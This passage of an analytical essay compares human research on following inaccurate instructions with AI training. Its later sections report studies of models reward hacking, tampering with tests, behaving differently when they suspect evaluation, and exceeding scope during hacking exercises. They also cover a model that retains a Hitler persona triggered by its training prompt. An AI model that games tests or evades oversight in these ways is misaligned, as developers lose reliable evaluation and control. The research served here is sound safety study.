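Timing is also a problem. In the invented example, an override and a bonus differ by only three choices after withdrawal, which an experimenter could easily miss. Stopping feedback at the same moment would help, because no new outcomes would correct an inflated value. An experimenter could show a recommendation for the same symbol on some trials and hide it on others, as Pereg and colleagues did, and end with trials that have neither the recommendation nor feedback. If people still favored the symbol more than its payoffs justified, the recommendation would probably have changed what they learned. They might also just remember the recommendation, so the experimenter should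 use enough symbols to make that difficult.

### From symbols to schedules

These models fit choices between symbols, and it is unclear how much they explain about schedules of reinforcement. Doll and colleagues' instructions were false from the start, whereas those in the standard test are accurate until the schedule changes. That almost rules out the starting value as an explanation in the standard test. After 100 accurate trials at a learning rate of 0.1, the starting value makes up less than 0.01% of the current value, so instructed and uninstructed people who had made the same choices would enter the change with the same expectations. The starting value could still matter indirectly, by keeping instructed people from trying anything else.

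A bonus or an override would last through those 100 trials. A bonus would also grow, because at the same learning rate it reaches only about 65% of its full size after ten choices. This agrees with the results of Harte and colleagues, who found greater persistence after 100 successful trials than after ten.

The tasks also differ in wording and stakes. "This symbol has the best chance of being correct" is a statement of fact, while "You must press slowly" is a command, so the symbol task may reveal more about trust than about obedience. Tardiff and colleagues also paid everyone $20 regardless of how well they chose, so participants lost no money by going along with the statement.

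Some instructions fit none of the four models. Before Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) told people about the structure of a more complex task, most tended to repeat rewarded actions. Afterwards, they relied much more on predicting what each action would lead to. The information changed how they learned rather than favoring one option, and it might well make people quicker to adjust. Shimoff and Matthews's instruction to treat pressing as a problem to solve may have worked similarly.

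The largest gap is that these equations describe choices from a short list of options, while a student on a schedule can press a telegraph key at any pace, and what a press earns may depend on the pause before it. To apply the equations to the slow-pressing experiment, a modeler would have to decide whether an early press that earned a point raises the value of pressing after three seconds, of pressing faster in general, or only of that one press. That choice would largely determine how quickly the simulated student sped up, with or without an instruction.

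## How soon are inaccurate instructions abandoned?

In the equations for learning from reward, halving the learning rate doubles the time a person takes to give up a poor option, whereas a large enough bonus keeps them choosing it indefinitely. An experimenter who stops watching too soon cannot tell slow adjustment from none, so much of the research on insensitivity is open to the criticism that instructions may only delay adjustment.

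Suppose that after the schedule changes, an uninstructed person who has not yet adjusted has a 10% chance of adjusting in each minute, while an instructed person has a 3% chance.

| Time since the change | Uninstructed people who have adjusted | Instructed people who have adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 65% | 26% |
| 25 minutes | 93% | 53% |
| 1 hour | Nearly all | 84% |
| 2 hours | Nearly all | 97% |

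Everyone in this example eventually adjusts, but a ten-minute test would suggest that instructions make about three-quarters of people insensitive. If some instructed people would never adjust, the last column would level off below 100%. To check for this, researchers would have to continue testing until hardly anyone was still changing, and few have. Harte and colleagues stopped 50 trials after their reversal, and Kissi and colleagues after 60. One of Shimoff and Matthews's instructed students sped up only in the session after the change, so a shorter experiment would have recorded a failure to adjust.

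Kissi and colleagues' results hint that the decline in following advice levels off, since as many people followed it in the third block after the reversal as in the second. But the blocks were so short that a slow decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Preschool children

Michael and Bernstein (1991) taught twelve preschool children a matching-to-sample task with four classes of items that went together. Some children learned from instructions, some by shaping and some by imitation. Once the children reached a set accuracy, the experimenters changed which choices were correct.

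All twelve children reached the standard again. Those who had learned by shaping got there slightly sooner than those who had learned from instructions or by imitation. Michael and Bernstein concluded that experience had overcome the insensitivity, and that teachers can use instructions without making children insensitive to later changes.

The slight difference in speed could easily be due to chance, since only twelve children were split among three ways of learning. It is more informative that every child adjusted, but this does not rule out that a minority of children would persist. Even if one child in five in general never adjusted, a group of twelve would include no such child about 7% of the time.

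The task also made adjustment fairly easy. A child who kept making the old choices would have encountered the new contingency almost immediately, unlike a student who keeps earning points at the old pace. Michael and Bernstein warned that their result may apply only to young children. Preschool children have had fewer years of reward for doing as told, so the compliance-history explanation predicts faster adjustment at this age. Testing that prediction would require giving adults the same task.

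### An instruction that goes wrong gradually

Hackenberg and Joker (1994), in *Instructional Versus Schedule Control of Humans' Choices in Situations of Diminishing Returns*, made an accurate instruction become inaccurate gradually, rather than all at once as in most experiments. Four adults repeatedly chose between two ways of earning a point, which they could later exchange for money. One option always took the same time to deliver its point. The other delivered its first point immediately, but the wait grew by a fixed amount with each point it delivered. Choosing the constant option reset the growing wait to zero.

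The best strategy is to take several points from the option with the growing wait, then choose the option with the constant wait once to reset the growing one. The instructions told people which sequence of choices to make, and at first this was the most profitable one. Hackenberg and Joker then increased the step by which the wait grew, usually by one second at a time, without changing the instructions. Later they reduced the step again.

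A calculation shows how slowly following such an instruction reduces the points people earn. It assumes that the constant option takes 60 seconds and that choosing takes no time. If a person takes *n* points from the growing option before each reset, and the step is *s* seconds, they earn *n* + 1 points every 60 + *s* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 seconds. With a one-second step, the best plan is to reset after ten points. The table compares a person who keeps to that plan with one who always uses the best plan.

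| Step | Best number of points before a reset | Points an hour from the best plan | Points an hour from resetting after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 377 | 377 |
| 2 seconds | 7 | 282 | 264 |
| 3 seconds | 5 or 6 | 240 | 203 |
| 4 seconds | 5 | 216 | 165 |
| 5 seconds | 4 | 200 | 139 |

When the step first increases, following the instruction loses only 18 points an hour. People learn little from small departures, because resetting after nine points instead of ten gains only about nine points an hour. The waits are also misleading, because even with a five-second step, the tenth point from the growing option requires a 45-second wait, which is still shorter than the wait for a point from the constant option. The benefit of an early reset comes later, in the short waits that follow it.

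All four of Hackenberg and Joker's participants soon followed the instructions, which narrowed the range of sequences they tried. They kept following them as the step grew and the instructions became less accurate, but each person eventually shifted to sequences that suited the schedule better. During the transition, their choices became more variable and, for stretches, they earned points more quickly.

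The detection explanation predicts this pattern. A person starts to vary their behavior, some of the variations earn more, and the person abandons the instruction. It is less clear why people started to vary their behavior. They may have noticed that they were earning less than before, or become bored.

The instructions became accurate again as the step came back down. People's choices then appeared sensitive to the schedule and were sometimes the best possible, but they did not always change in line with it. Hackenberg and Joker took this to mean that other factors were also involved.

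The loss from following the instructions grew as the sessions went on, so the experiment cannot show whether people abandoned the instructions because they had spent long enough on the task or because they were losing enough. An experimenter could separate these explanations by holding the step at two or three seconds for some people and seeing whether they ever stopped following the instructions.

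### Fines for breaking the rule

*The Effects of Response-Cost Punishment on Instructional Control During a Choice Task* (2013) describes an experiment on the same kind of task with seven adults. In one phase, they lost money whenever they departed from the instructions, and in the other there was no fine.

All four people who completed both phases kept more closely to the instructions when there was a fine. With the fine, the instructions also had to become less accurate before two of these people regularly departed from them. Of the other three people, one showed little sign of following the instructions until the experimenters increased the fine, and two followed them so persistently that they completed only one phase. But people still broke the rule when doing so earned more than following it.

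Fox (2010) used a similar procedure in a master's thesis, *Effects of Punishment on Instructional Control of Human Choice*, and found that fines did not affect when people began to deviate from the instructions. The fines did seem to make people follow the instructions more consistently until then.

Unlike most research on compliance history, these experiments punished disobedience even when it was otherwise more profitable. If people were simply comparing what each course of action would earn, a fine should have delayed everyone's departure from the instructions, provided it was large enough to matter at the next step. It delayed only two people out of four. An ordinary person's fear of disapproval may be a weaker deterrent than a certain fine, in which case it would prolong obedience even less. But a fine is easier to weigh against a point than disapproval is, and some people may be reluctant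 to disappoint an experimenter no matter how much they would earn by disobeying.

### Following an instruction part of the time

People may follow an instruction only some of the time, so there may be no single point at which they abandon it. In the two-key experiment that varied how often instructions were right, people's compliance rose and fell with accuracy, and it also depended on how accurate the instructions had been earlier in the experiment. Someone who has learned to trust an instruction may therefore keep following it fairly often after it becomes unreliable, and someone who has learned to distrust one may be slow to use it after it improves.

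Always following an inaccurate instruction can earn more than following it some of the time. If an instruction names the correct one of two keys 60% of the time, a person who always follows it earns about 60 points in 100 tries, while a person who follows it on a random 60% of tries earns about 52. A person earns the most by following the instruction every time until it is right less than half of the time, and then always doing the opposite. An experimenter who sees someone obeying an instruction that is often wrong should therefore check whether disobeying would have earned more points.

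People sometimes make little use of an accurate description once they have experience of their own. Viúdez, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Instructional control in choice tasks*, discuss a 2011 experiment by Lejarraga and Gonzalez in which some people read the odds of each gamble and also saw the results of their choices. Their choices were almost identical to those of people who saw only the results. This finding seems to conflict with decades of research on the influence of instructions.

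Viúdez and colleagues noticed that the gambles in such experiments usually pay about the same on average, so people lose little by ignoring the description. In their first experiment, one option was clearly better. Forty-seven students in Mexico made 100 choices between a 40% and a 20% chance of a point, and another 100 between a 40% and an 80% chance. Students who could read the odds chose the better option more often, by about half a standard deviation in each case. The differences were only just significant on one-tailed tests.

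Viúdez and colleagues' second experiment used interval schedules whose rewards differed in size but had the same expected value. They found no evidence that descriptions affected students' choices, though they tested only ten students. A description seems to matter more when it identifies an option worth choosing. The experiment shows that people can have a description in front of them without being controlled by it, but because the descriptions were accurate, it doesn't show how soon people abandon false ones.

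After each choice in the first experiment, students saw what they had earned and what they would have earned from the other option, so they could learn about an alternative without choosing it. A similar display in the standard test could show students how many points another pace would have earned. They could then learn that the instruction was out of date without disobeying it, and a lack of information could not explain why anyone still followed it.

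### Persistence that costs nothing

Giving people more time may have no effect if the old behavior still works. In *Effects of Experimenter- and Participant-Delivered Instructions on Human Schedule Performance*, Fujii and Okouchi (2017) argue that people generally abandon inaccurate instructions that lead to bad consequences and keep following those that do not, as Galizio's volunteers did. They note, however, that some results by Hayes and colleagues do not fit this pattern.

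Their own experiment compared instructions from the experimenter with those from another student. Eight Japanese students worked in pairs, with partners in separate spaces. One student in each pair pressed a key on a schedule that alternated between requiring 25 presses and requiring a five-second pause. The other worked on five-second fixed intervals throughout. After each session, the students wrote down how to earn points, and the experimenter passed each student's description to the partner.

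The students on the interval schedule read sincere advice from someone on a different schedule. It told them to press rapidly when the screen showed one color and slowly when it showed another, although the contingency was the same for both colors. In another condition, the experimenter gave the instructions. Each condition lasted at least six sessions, or about 48 minutes of work, and continued until both students' pressing was stable.

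By the end, three of the four students on interval schedules pressed faster when the experimenter's instruction called for fast pressing than when it called for slow pressing. None did so with the partner's advice. The students had plenty of time to discover that speed made no difference, but following the experimenter required only effort, so they had no strong reason to stop.

The difference between the two sources suggests that authority can prolong compliance. Fujii and Okouchi compare this difference with Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people were less willing to give someone electric shocks when the order came from another participant rather than the experimenter. But students may also trust an experimenter to know how the task works, and discount the guesses of someone who is still learning it. The source of the instructions did not make this difference among the students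 who alternated between 25 presses and a pause and would have lost points by following inaccurate advice.

### People who do not stop

People also differ in how readily they give up an instruction under the same conditions. In Wulfert and co-workers' experiment, every participant who scored high on rigidity kept following an inaccurate instruction that earned nothing, while most who scored low dropped it. This persistence cannot be explained simply by participants losing nothing by following the instruction, and both groups had the same opportunity to discover that it was wrong.

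An average delay would hide such differences, because it combines people who adjust fully with people who never adjust.

In *The Role of Dispositional Rule-Following and Metaphors About Psychological Flexibility*, Lyons and Zettle (2025) used newer questionnaires that measure people's general tendencies toward tracking and pliance. One tracking item is "I make decisions based on my experience and not what others say." One pliance item is "To feel good about myself, I need other people's approval."

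The 105 students then spent 20 minutes clicking a button. They started with 200 points, each a chance to win a $15 gift card. About every tenth click lost a point, while a click after a pause of at least 15 seconds gained five. Clicking every 15 seconds would have added about 390 points by the end, and clicking once a second would have lost about 120. The screen turned green for gains and red for losses, and the experimenter left the room.

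Judges who reviewed each student's points over time decided that 77 of the 105 had changed from losing points to gaining them steadily. The proportion was 83% among students with high tracking scores and 64% among those with low scores. Pliance made no reliable difference, though students with high pliance scores did slightly better. Before the task, some students had read a story about killing a plant by overwatering it, which hinted that clicking less might be better. They did no better than students who had read something irrelevant.

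These students were told only to end with as many points as possible, not to click quickly, so the experiment does not show whether people with high pliance scores take longer to abandon an inaccurate instruction. Once fast clicking lost points, obeying the instruction meant slowing down, which may be why high pliance did no harm.

Students high in tracking may have adjusted more often partly because they understood the task better. Eight students misstated the goal when asked about it afterwards, and Lyons and Zettle's statistics imply that none of them adjusted. Students who stated the goal correctly also had higher tracking scores on average. If all eight who misstated it were low in tracking, leaving them out would mean that 83% of the students high in tracking adjusted, against 76% of those low in tracking, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

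The 28 students who did not adjust, more than a quarter of the group, failed to slow down for 20 minutes even though they could see their losses and had not been told to click fast. Lyons and Zettle cite an earlier estimate that 47% of people who receive vague instructions do not respond differently to different schedules. Without an uninstructed group for comparison, an experimenter could easily blame such failures on an instruction.

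### What it takes to abandon an instruction

The experiments suggest that people are likely to abandon an inaccurate instruction when they experience the consequences of its being wrong, lose something they care about by following it, and have enough time to learn this.

| Experiment | Contact with the changed contingency | Loss from following the instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii and Okouchi, instructions from the experimenter | Available at any speed | Effort | Three of four persisted |
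| Shimoff and Matthews, ratio schedule | Slight for those who kept a steady pace | About 11 cents a minute | Five of eight persisted |
| Kissi and colleagues, request | Almost immediate | Points with no cash value | 14 of 15 persisted |
| Hackenberg and Joker | Limited until people varied their choices | Small at first, then larger | All four eventually adjusted |
| Michael and Bernstein | Almost immediate | Correct answers | All twelve adjusted |

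More time lets people gather evidence and lets losses accumulate. It may make no difference to a person who never tries anything else or who loses nothing by obeying. A larger loss can also make contact more informative, since people are more likely to notice it. The four conditions are therefore hard to vary separately, and meeting all of them does not guarantee that a particular person will adjust, as the rigid participants showed. An instruction's inaccuracy is also not always what keeps people from adjusting, since Fox and Kyonka found insensitivity even in people who had not followed the rule.

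The detection explanation easily accounts for delays in abandoning an instruction, since people need time to gather evidence of the change. It less easily explains why some people keep following an instruction long after doing so has stopped earning them anything.

Delayed adjustment is hard to reconcile with Shimoff and Matthews's claim that insensitivity defines instructional control. If instructed behavior were insensitive by nature, more time on the new contingency should not by itself lead anyone to adjust. The weaker claim that people learn less from each outcome while following an instruction does predict a delay.

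The compliance-history explanation is consistent with both delayed abandonment and lasting persistence, because tracking should fade as an instruction keeps failing, but pliance may not. This makes the explanation hard to refute unless the experimenter controls the relevant history.

Social demand fits Hackenberg and Joker's results fairly well, because people had to give up more to please the experimenter as the instructions became less accurate. It is a weaker explanation when people change after a long period in which neither the instruction nor the loss from following it has changed. Someone who already knew that another response would earn more, and followed the instruction only to please the experimenter, would have no new reason to disobey after 20 minutes. They might grow tired of being helpful, or come to believe that the experimenter really wanted a high score. Otherwise, the delay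 must be the time people took to detect what they were losing by obeying.

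## What do the explanations imply about prompts overriding training in AI models?

Developers of AI models also give instructions that can conflict with rewards. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes a response to a prompt, which can contain a question, a task or standing instructions. The response also depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict a huge body of text. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses and apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely.

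A computer program often assigns the reward, for example by running tests on code that the model has written. Models sometimes find ways to pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer may forbid this in the prompt. If reward hacking still earns reward, the model is in a similar position to a student who has read "You must press slowly" but is on a schedule that gives more reward for pressing faster.

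### Three kinds of conflict

The claim that a prompt can override training may refer to any of three situations.

| Conflict | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt against an existing tendency | Nothing, because the weights are fixed | A user forbids a model to edit failing tests, which it often does |
| Prompt against feedback within a session | What the model has read, but not its weights | The model reads that its honest solution failed, and tries again |
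| Prompt against reward during training | The weights | The prompt forbids editing the tests, but training rewards any response that passes them |

A conflict between a prompt and rewards closely resembles the human experiments only if it happens during training, when the rewards keep changing the model while the instruction stays the same. A model with fixed weights can disobey a prompt or react to what it reads, but no reward makes it more likely to do the same in its next session.

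### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations were proposed for people, so applying them to models is an analogy. The table shows what each one predicts when a prompt forbids a behavior that earns reward.

| Explanation | Prediction if it carried over to models |
|---|---|
| Consequences lose control | The prompt shields behavior from reward, so violations that earn reward do little to increase later violations |
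| Poor contact with the contingency | The prompt holds until the model, by trying different responses, finds a violation that earns reward |
| Compliance history | The prompt holds as far as earlier training rewarded the model for following such prompts |
| Social demand | The prompt holds better when the model appears to be under test |

Compliance history has the closest counterpart in AI models, since developers reward models for following instructions and can keep records of those rewards. Social demand has a looser counterpart. A model has no course credit or approval to lose, but training may have taught it to respond differently to signs of a test.

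Much of the evidence comes from models with fixed weights. This evidence can be relevant to compliance history and social demand, but it reveals little about the first two predictions, which are about learning.

### How much the wording matters

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks with tests altered to contradict the written description, for example by requiring a function to return 5 where the description called for 4. A model could pass only by violating the description, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

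They compared four prompts that all forbade changing the tests. The loosest also asked the model to pass all the tests. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to tailor its code to the tests.

| Model and tasks | Cheating with a looser prompt | Cheating with the strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short tasks | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short tasks | More than 85% | 33% |
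| GPT-5, tasks with several files | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, tasks with several files | 55% | 50% |

On the short tasks, removing the request to pass all tests made little difference, and GPT-5 and o3 both still cheated more than 85% of the time. The models seem to have treated passing as the goal unless the prompt explained what to do about a faulty test. Some of what looks like disobedience may therefore be a reasonable guess about which of two conflicting demands the programmer cares about. Shimoff and Matthews's students faced a similar ambiguity when they were told both to earn points and to press slowly.

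Ambiguity explains the results on the longer tasks less well, because the strict prompt barely helped there. Compliance history could explain the difference if, in long tasks, training had rewarded these models more often for passing tests than for respecting written descriptions. To check this, researchers would need to know what each model's training had rewarded.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison. They tried several prompts that asked for code tailored to a particular test, and none produced any reward hacking in a version of the Qwen 2 model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In models that had been, prompts requesting an unwanted behavior often produced it. A prompt apparently has little effect on a model that has never learned to obey prompts, as the compliance-history explanation would predict. But the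 models differed in other ways too, and the comparison does not show that rewarding obedience more makes a model follow a prompt for longer when a competing reward favors other behavior.

Individual cases show that an explicit prohibition can fail. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 and other models had cheated in its evaluations. In May 2026, Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* described another test, in which an Anthropic agent found a loophole even though its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. These cases show that violations occur, but not how often, and working around a technical restriction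 is not the same as disobeying an instruction in a prompt.

Zhong and colleagues also gave models feedback within a session, letting them submit several attempts and read about the tests they had failed. Average cheating on the longer tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. The models may have become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts failed, or they may just have had more chances to cheat.

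Giving the models an acceptable way to stop had a larger effect. When they could flag a faulty task for a human and quit, GPT-5's cheating rate on these tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Some models, then, follow a prohibition more reliably when the prompt also gives them an alternative. The models' weights did not change, so these results are evidence about how instructions affect a trained model's behavior, not about whether instructions protect that behavior from being changed by reward.

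### When the model appears to be under test

If social demand has a counterpart in models, models should follow instructions more closely when they suspect a test. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Opus 4.6, according to a February 2026 report by the news outlet Upstox. The model sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation, and when it suspected either, it generally complied more with safety expectations. Anthropic called the effect "moderate."

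The result is in the predicted direction, but no experimenter assigned suspicion at random. A scenario that looks like a test may also be less tempting or make the right answer more obvious. A better experiment would add a sign of testing to half of a set of otherwise identical tasks and compare how often the model broke the same instruction in each half.

An evaluation can also be useless as a guide to a model's ordinary behavior if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes three scenarios that gave the model opportunities for extreme misconduct. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because the model so often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Experiments on people have the same problem, because volunteers always know they are in an experiment.

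Believing that a situation is a test does not always make a model more restrained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Evaluators in such an exercise want the model to break into systems, so a model that did what they seemed to want would hack more freely if it believed that nothing was real.

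The social demand explanation therefore predicts that a model will do whatever the test seems to call for. That prediction is hard to refute unless researchers establish beforehand what a model is likely to infer from the test. These four incidents cannot settle the matter, because no comparison group did the same exercise without being told it was a simulation. They were also very rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

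Violations were more frequent in a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The evaluators had deliberately enabled internet access in this case. However, going beyond the intended scope does not necessarily mean breaking a written instruction.

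Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning the model had shown in one of the four earlier incidents, but could not identify a single root cause. Even when a model's history is on record, it can be difficult to say which part of it explains a particular act.

### Forbidding what training rewards

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the human experiments by keeping a prohibition in the prompt while reinforcement learning rewarded breaking it. The task is based on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one for its answer and one containing a test. It is rewarded whenever the test passes, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. The researchers separately recorded whether it had really solved the puzzle, but did not use this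 in training.

The researchers studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned on worked examples, a few of which included tampering. After reinforcement learning without any countermeasure, the model tampered in about 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. The researchers then tried several countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Tampering | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 96% at the end | Fell sharply |
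| Milder prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Stricter prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Smaller reward for tampering | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing examples of tampering before training | Near zero | About 78% |

The model rarely tampered under the prohibitions, even though tampering would have earned the full reward on every puzzle. This looks like evidence that a prompt can keep reward from changing a model's behavior.

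But with the stricter prohibition, the model solved no puzzles and tampered with fewer than a fifth, so it failed to earn the reward on more than 80% of its attempts. A student who keeps pressing slowly is still following the instruction, whereas this model was not solving puzzles as instructed. The training seems to have broken down in some other way, and a model that can hardly do the task will not tamper much either. The milder prohibition gives better evidence, although the model still solved about half as many puzzles as it did when the researchers had removed the examples of tampering.

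A smaller reward for tampering worked better because it changed the contingency itself. In the strongest version, tampering earned a quarter of the reward for a real solution, which was still more than failing earned. But a model that could solve the puzzle now earned more by solving it than by tampering.

The experiment also differs from the standard test in that the prohibition conflicted with the reward from the beginning, whereas the students' instructions were accurate until the schedule changed. To reproduce the human sequence, researchers would have to train a model under a prompt that forbids tampering, on tests it could not tamper with, and then make tampering possible partway through without changing the prompt.

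### Finding the rewarded violation

A prohibition could also keep tampering rare by preventing the model from encountering the reward for it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model produces, so the contact explanation follows almost directly in the simplest version of the method.

Suppose that a model tampers on a proportion *p* of its attempts, and that tampering earns 1 while anything else earns 0. Training then increases the log-odds of tampering, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), at a speed proportional to

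*p* × (1 − *p*)

The first factor reflects how often the model tampers and can therefore be rewarded for it. The second reflects how much each rewarded instance changes the model, which is less when the model already tampers most of the time.

If a prohibition lowers *p* from 1% to 0.1%, the second factor, 1 − *p*, only rises from 0.99 to 0.999. Each rewarded violation has about as much effect as before, but violations are ten times rarer, so the model takes about nine times as long to reach a tampering rate of 50%. If training stops before then, the prohibition will seem to have worked, even though tampering would eventually have become common with more training. Real training is more complicated because honest solutions also earn reward and compete with tampering.

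This calculation suggests how to test whether prompts also weaken the effect of reward. If they did, each rewarded violation would change the model less, and the delay would be longer than the rarity of violations could explain. A developer can record every rewarded violation, though a similar record for a student pressing a key would have been much harder to interpret. Researchers could train the same model with and without a prohibition and compare the two versions after an equal number of rewarded violations. Khalifa and colleagues instead compared rates over the course of training, which mixes the effect of rarer violations with any weakening of the effect of reward.

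Their other experiments show how much depends on whether a model discovers the loophole. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper, although the loophole was open to all of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the rest on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2%, or roughly 190, included tampering. Several then learned to tamper during reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the tampering examples from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its tampering stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the reward was the same.

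They also varied the proportion of tampering examples in a fixed set of 2,000. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, ended up tampering about 80% of the time whether the proportion was 5%, 10% or 20%, but it reached that rate sooner when the proportion was higher. For two other models, the lowest proportion also led to a lower final rate. Here too, a short experiment could not have distinguished a delay from a lasting difference.

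Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, also found that reward hacking depended on whether the model discovered it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using prompts that hinted at loopholes. Some runs never learned to exploit the loopholes, but those that did ended up exploiting them nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers first trained the model on documents that described the loopholes approvingly, nearly every run was reward hacking after 10 to 15 training steps. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), reward hacking reached 49.8% once the model had discovered it.

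These results support the idea that reward has little effect on a behavior the model never tries. They are weaker evidence about instructions, because the differences in discovery came from examples, hints and documents, and none of those runs depended on a prohibition. Besides showing the models that tampering was possible, the examples may have made them more willing to do it.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

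Researchers have learned more about how prompts affect training from a technique that does the opposite of forbidding. In inoculation prompting, a developer asks for the unwanted behavior during training in order to see less of it afterwards. It works as follows:

1. The developer starts with training examples that show a useful skill together with an unwanted behavior.
2. The developer adds an instruction to each prompt that requests the unwanted behavior, and leaves the responses as they are.
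3. The model trains on these examples in the usual way.
4. The developer removes the instruction when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered other questions in English, but still often used capitals. When the prompt instead included an instruction about capitals, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

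Wichers and colleagues applied the technique to reward hacking. They trained Qwen 2 on programming solutions that all worked only for the test in the prompt. When the training prompts requested such solutions, the trained model wrote more correct programs and hacked less than it did after ordinary training. Unrelated instructions, such as to avoid a particular programming language, worked much less well.

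Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behavior less surprising. If the prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on one has little to correct. To see how much difference this could make, consider a hypothetical model that shows the unwanted behavior 1% of the time under ordinary prompts and is trained until it does so 95% of the time under the training prompt. Suppose also that any change in log-odds carries over fully to ordinary prompts.

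| Training prompt | Rate under that prompt before training | Change in log-odds needed | Rate under ordinary prompts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the behavior | 90% | 0.7 | 2% |
| Does not mention it | 1% | 7.5 | 95% |
| Forbids it | 0.1% | 9.9 | 99.5% |

When the prompt requests a behavior, the model has so little to learn that the behavior hardly spreads. By the same reasoning, a model that learned to violate a prohibition would end up with a stronger general tendency to misbehave than one that had never read a prohibition. The example only implies this, and it would not hold if the model learned to violate only that particular prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes a related method, recontextualization, which avoids the problem by having the model write its responses under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then train on them under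 prompts that permit it.

The account resembles blocking, in which an earlier cue leaves little to learn about a new one. If the account is right, prompts that produce more of the unwanted behavior before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues checked this in four settings and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

The version of Qwen 2 that had not learned to follow instructions fits less well. The prompts produced no reward hacking in it before training, yet they still inoculated it. They may have made hacked solutions somewhat less surprising to the model without making it write any. Or the model may have learned during training to associate the behavior with the prompts. Africa and Holmes say that Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, whatever it says.

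### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues trained models to copy examples, without rewarding their behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to reinforcement learning at Anthropic. According to Jose and Stastny, models in that work that learned to reward hack in programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not develop the wider misbehavior.

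Jose and Stastny found the same in their own experiment, using a prompt that included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Models trained with this prompt learned to reward hack, but scored about the same on tests of wider misbehavior as models that had never learned to. The prompt changed what else the models learned from being rewarded, but did not stop the reward from changing their behavior.

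The researchers then tried teaching the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Afterwards the model endorsed this view, even when challenged. But once it had learned to reward hack, it misbehaved more widely than models trained with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. Its misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Stating the idea in the prompt during training had an effect that prior training on it did not. This matters for compliance history because what a model has learned to say about a behavior may be a poor guide to how later rewards will change it.

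Other reinforcement learning results are less favorable to inoculation. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, inoculation reduced reward hacking only partially and inconsistently. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation nearly eliminated tampering once they removed the instruction, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered.

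Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Jose and Stastny tested whether reward hacking led to other kinds of misbehavior, while Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the tampering itself continued. Inoculation also has a drawback in reinforcement learning that it doesn't have when a model copies examples. A prompt that permits reward hacking makes the model do it more, so the model finds the rewarded violation sooner, as we would expect under the contact explanation.

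### The behavior stays attached to the prompt

An inoculated model usually retains the unwanted behavior and can show it again when the instruction returns. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to a question in the same format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character," most versions of the model did so rarely or never. When the researchers put that instruction back, the rate was close to 100%.

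Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters," could also bring the behavior back. The models had evidently learned to respond more to an instruction's resemblance to the training prompt than to its meaning. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower effect.

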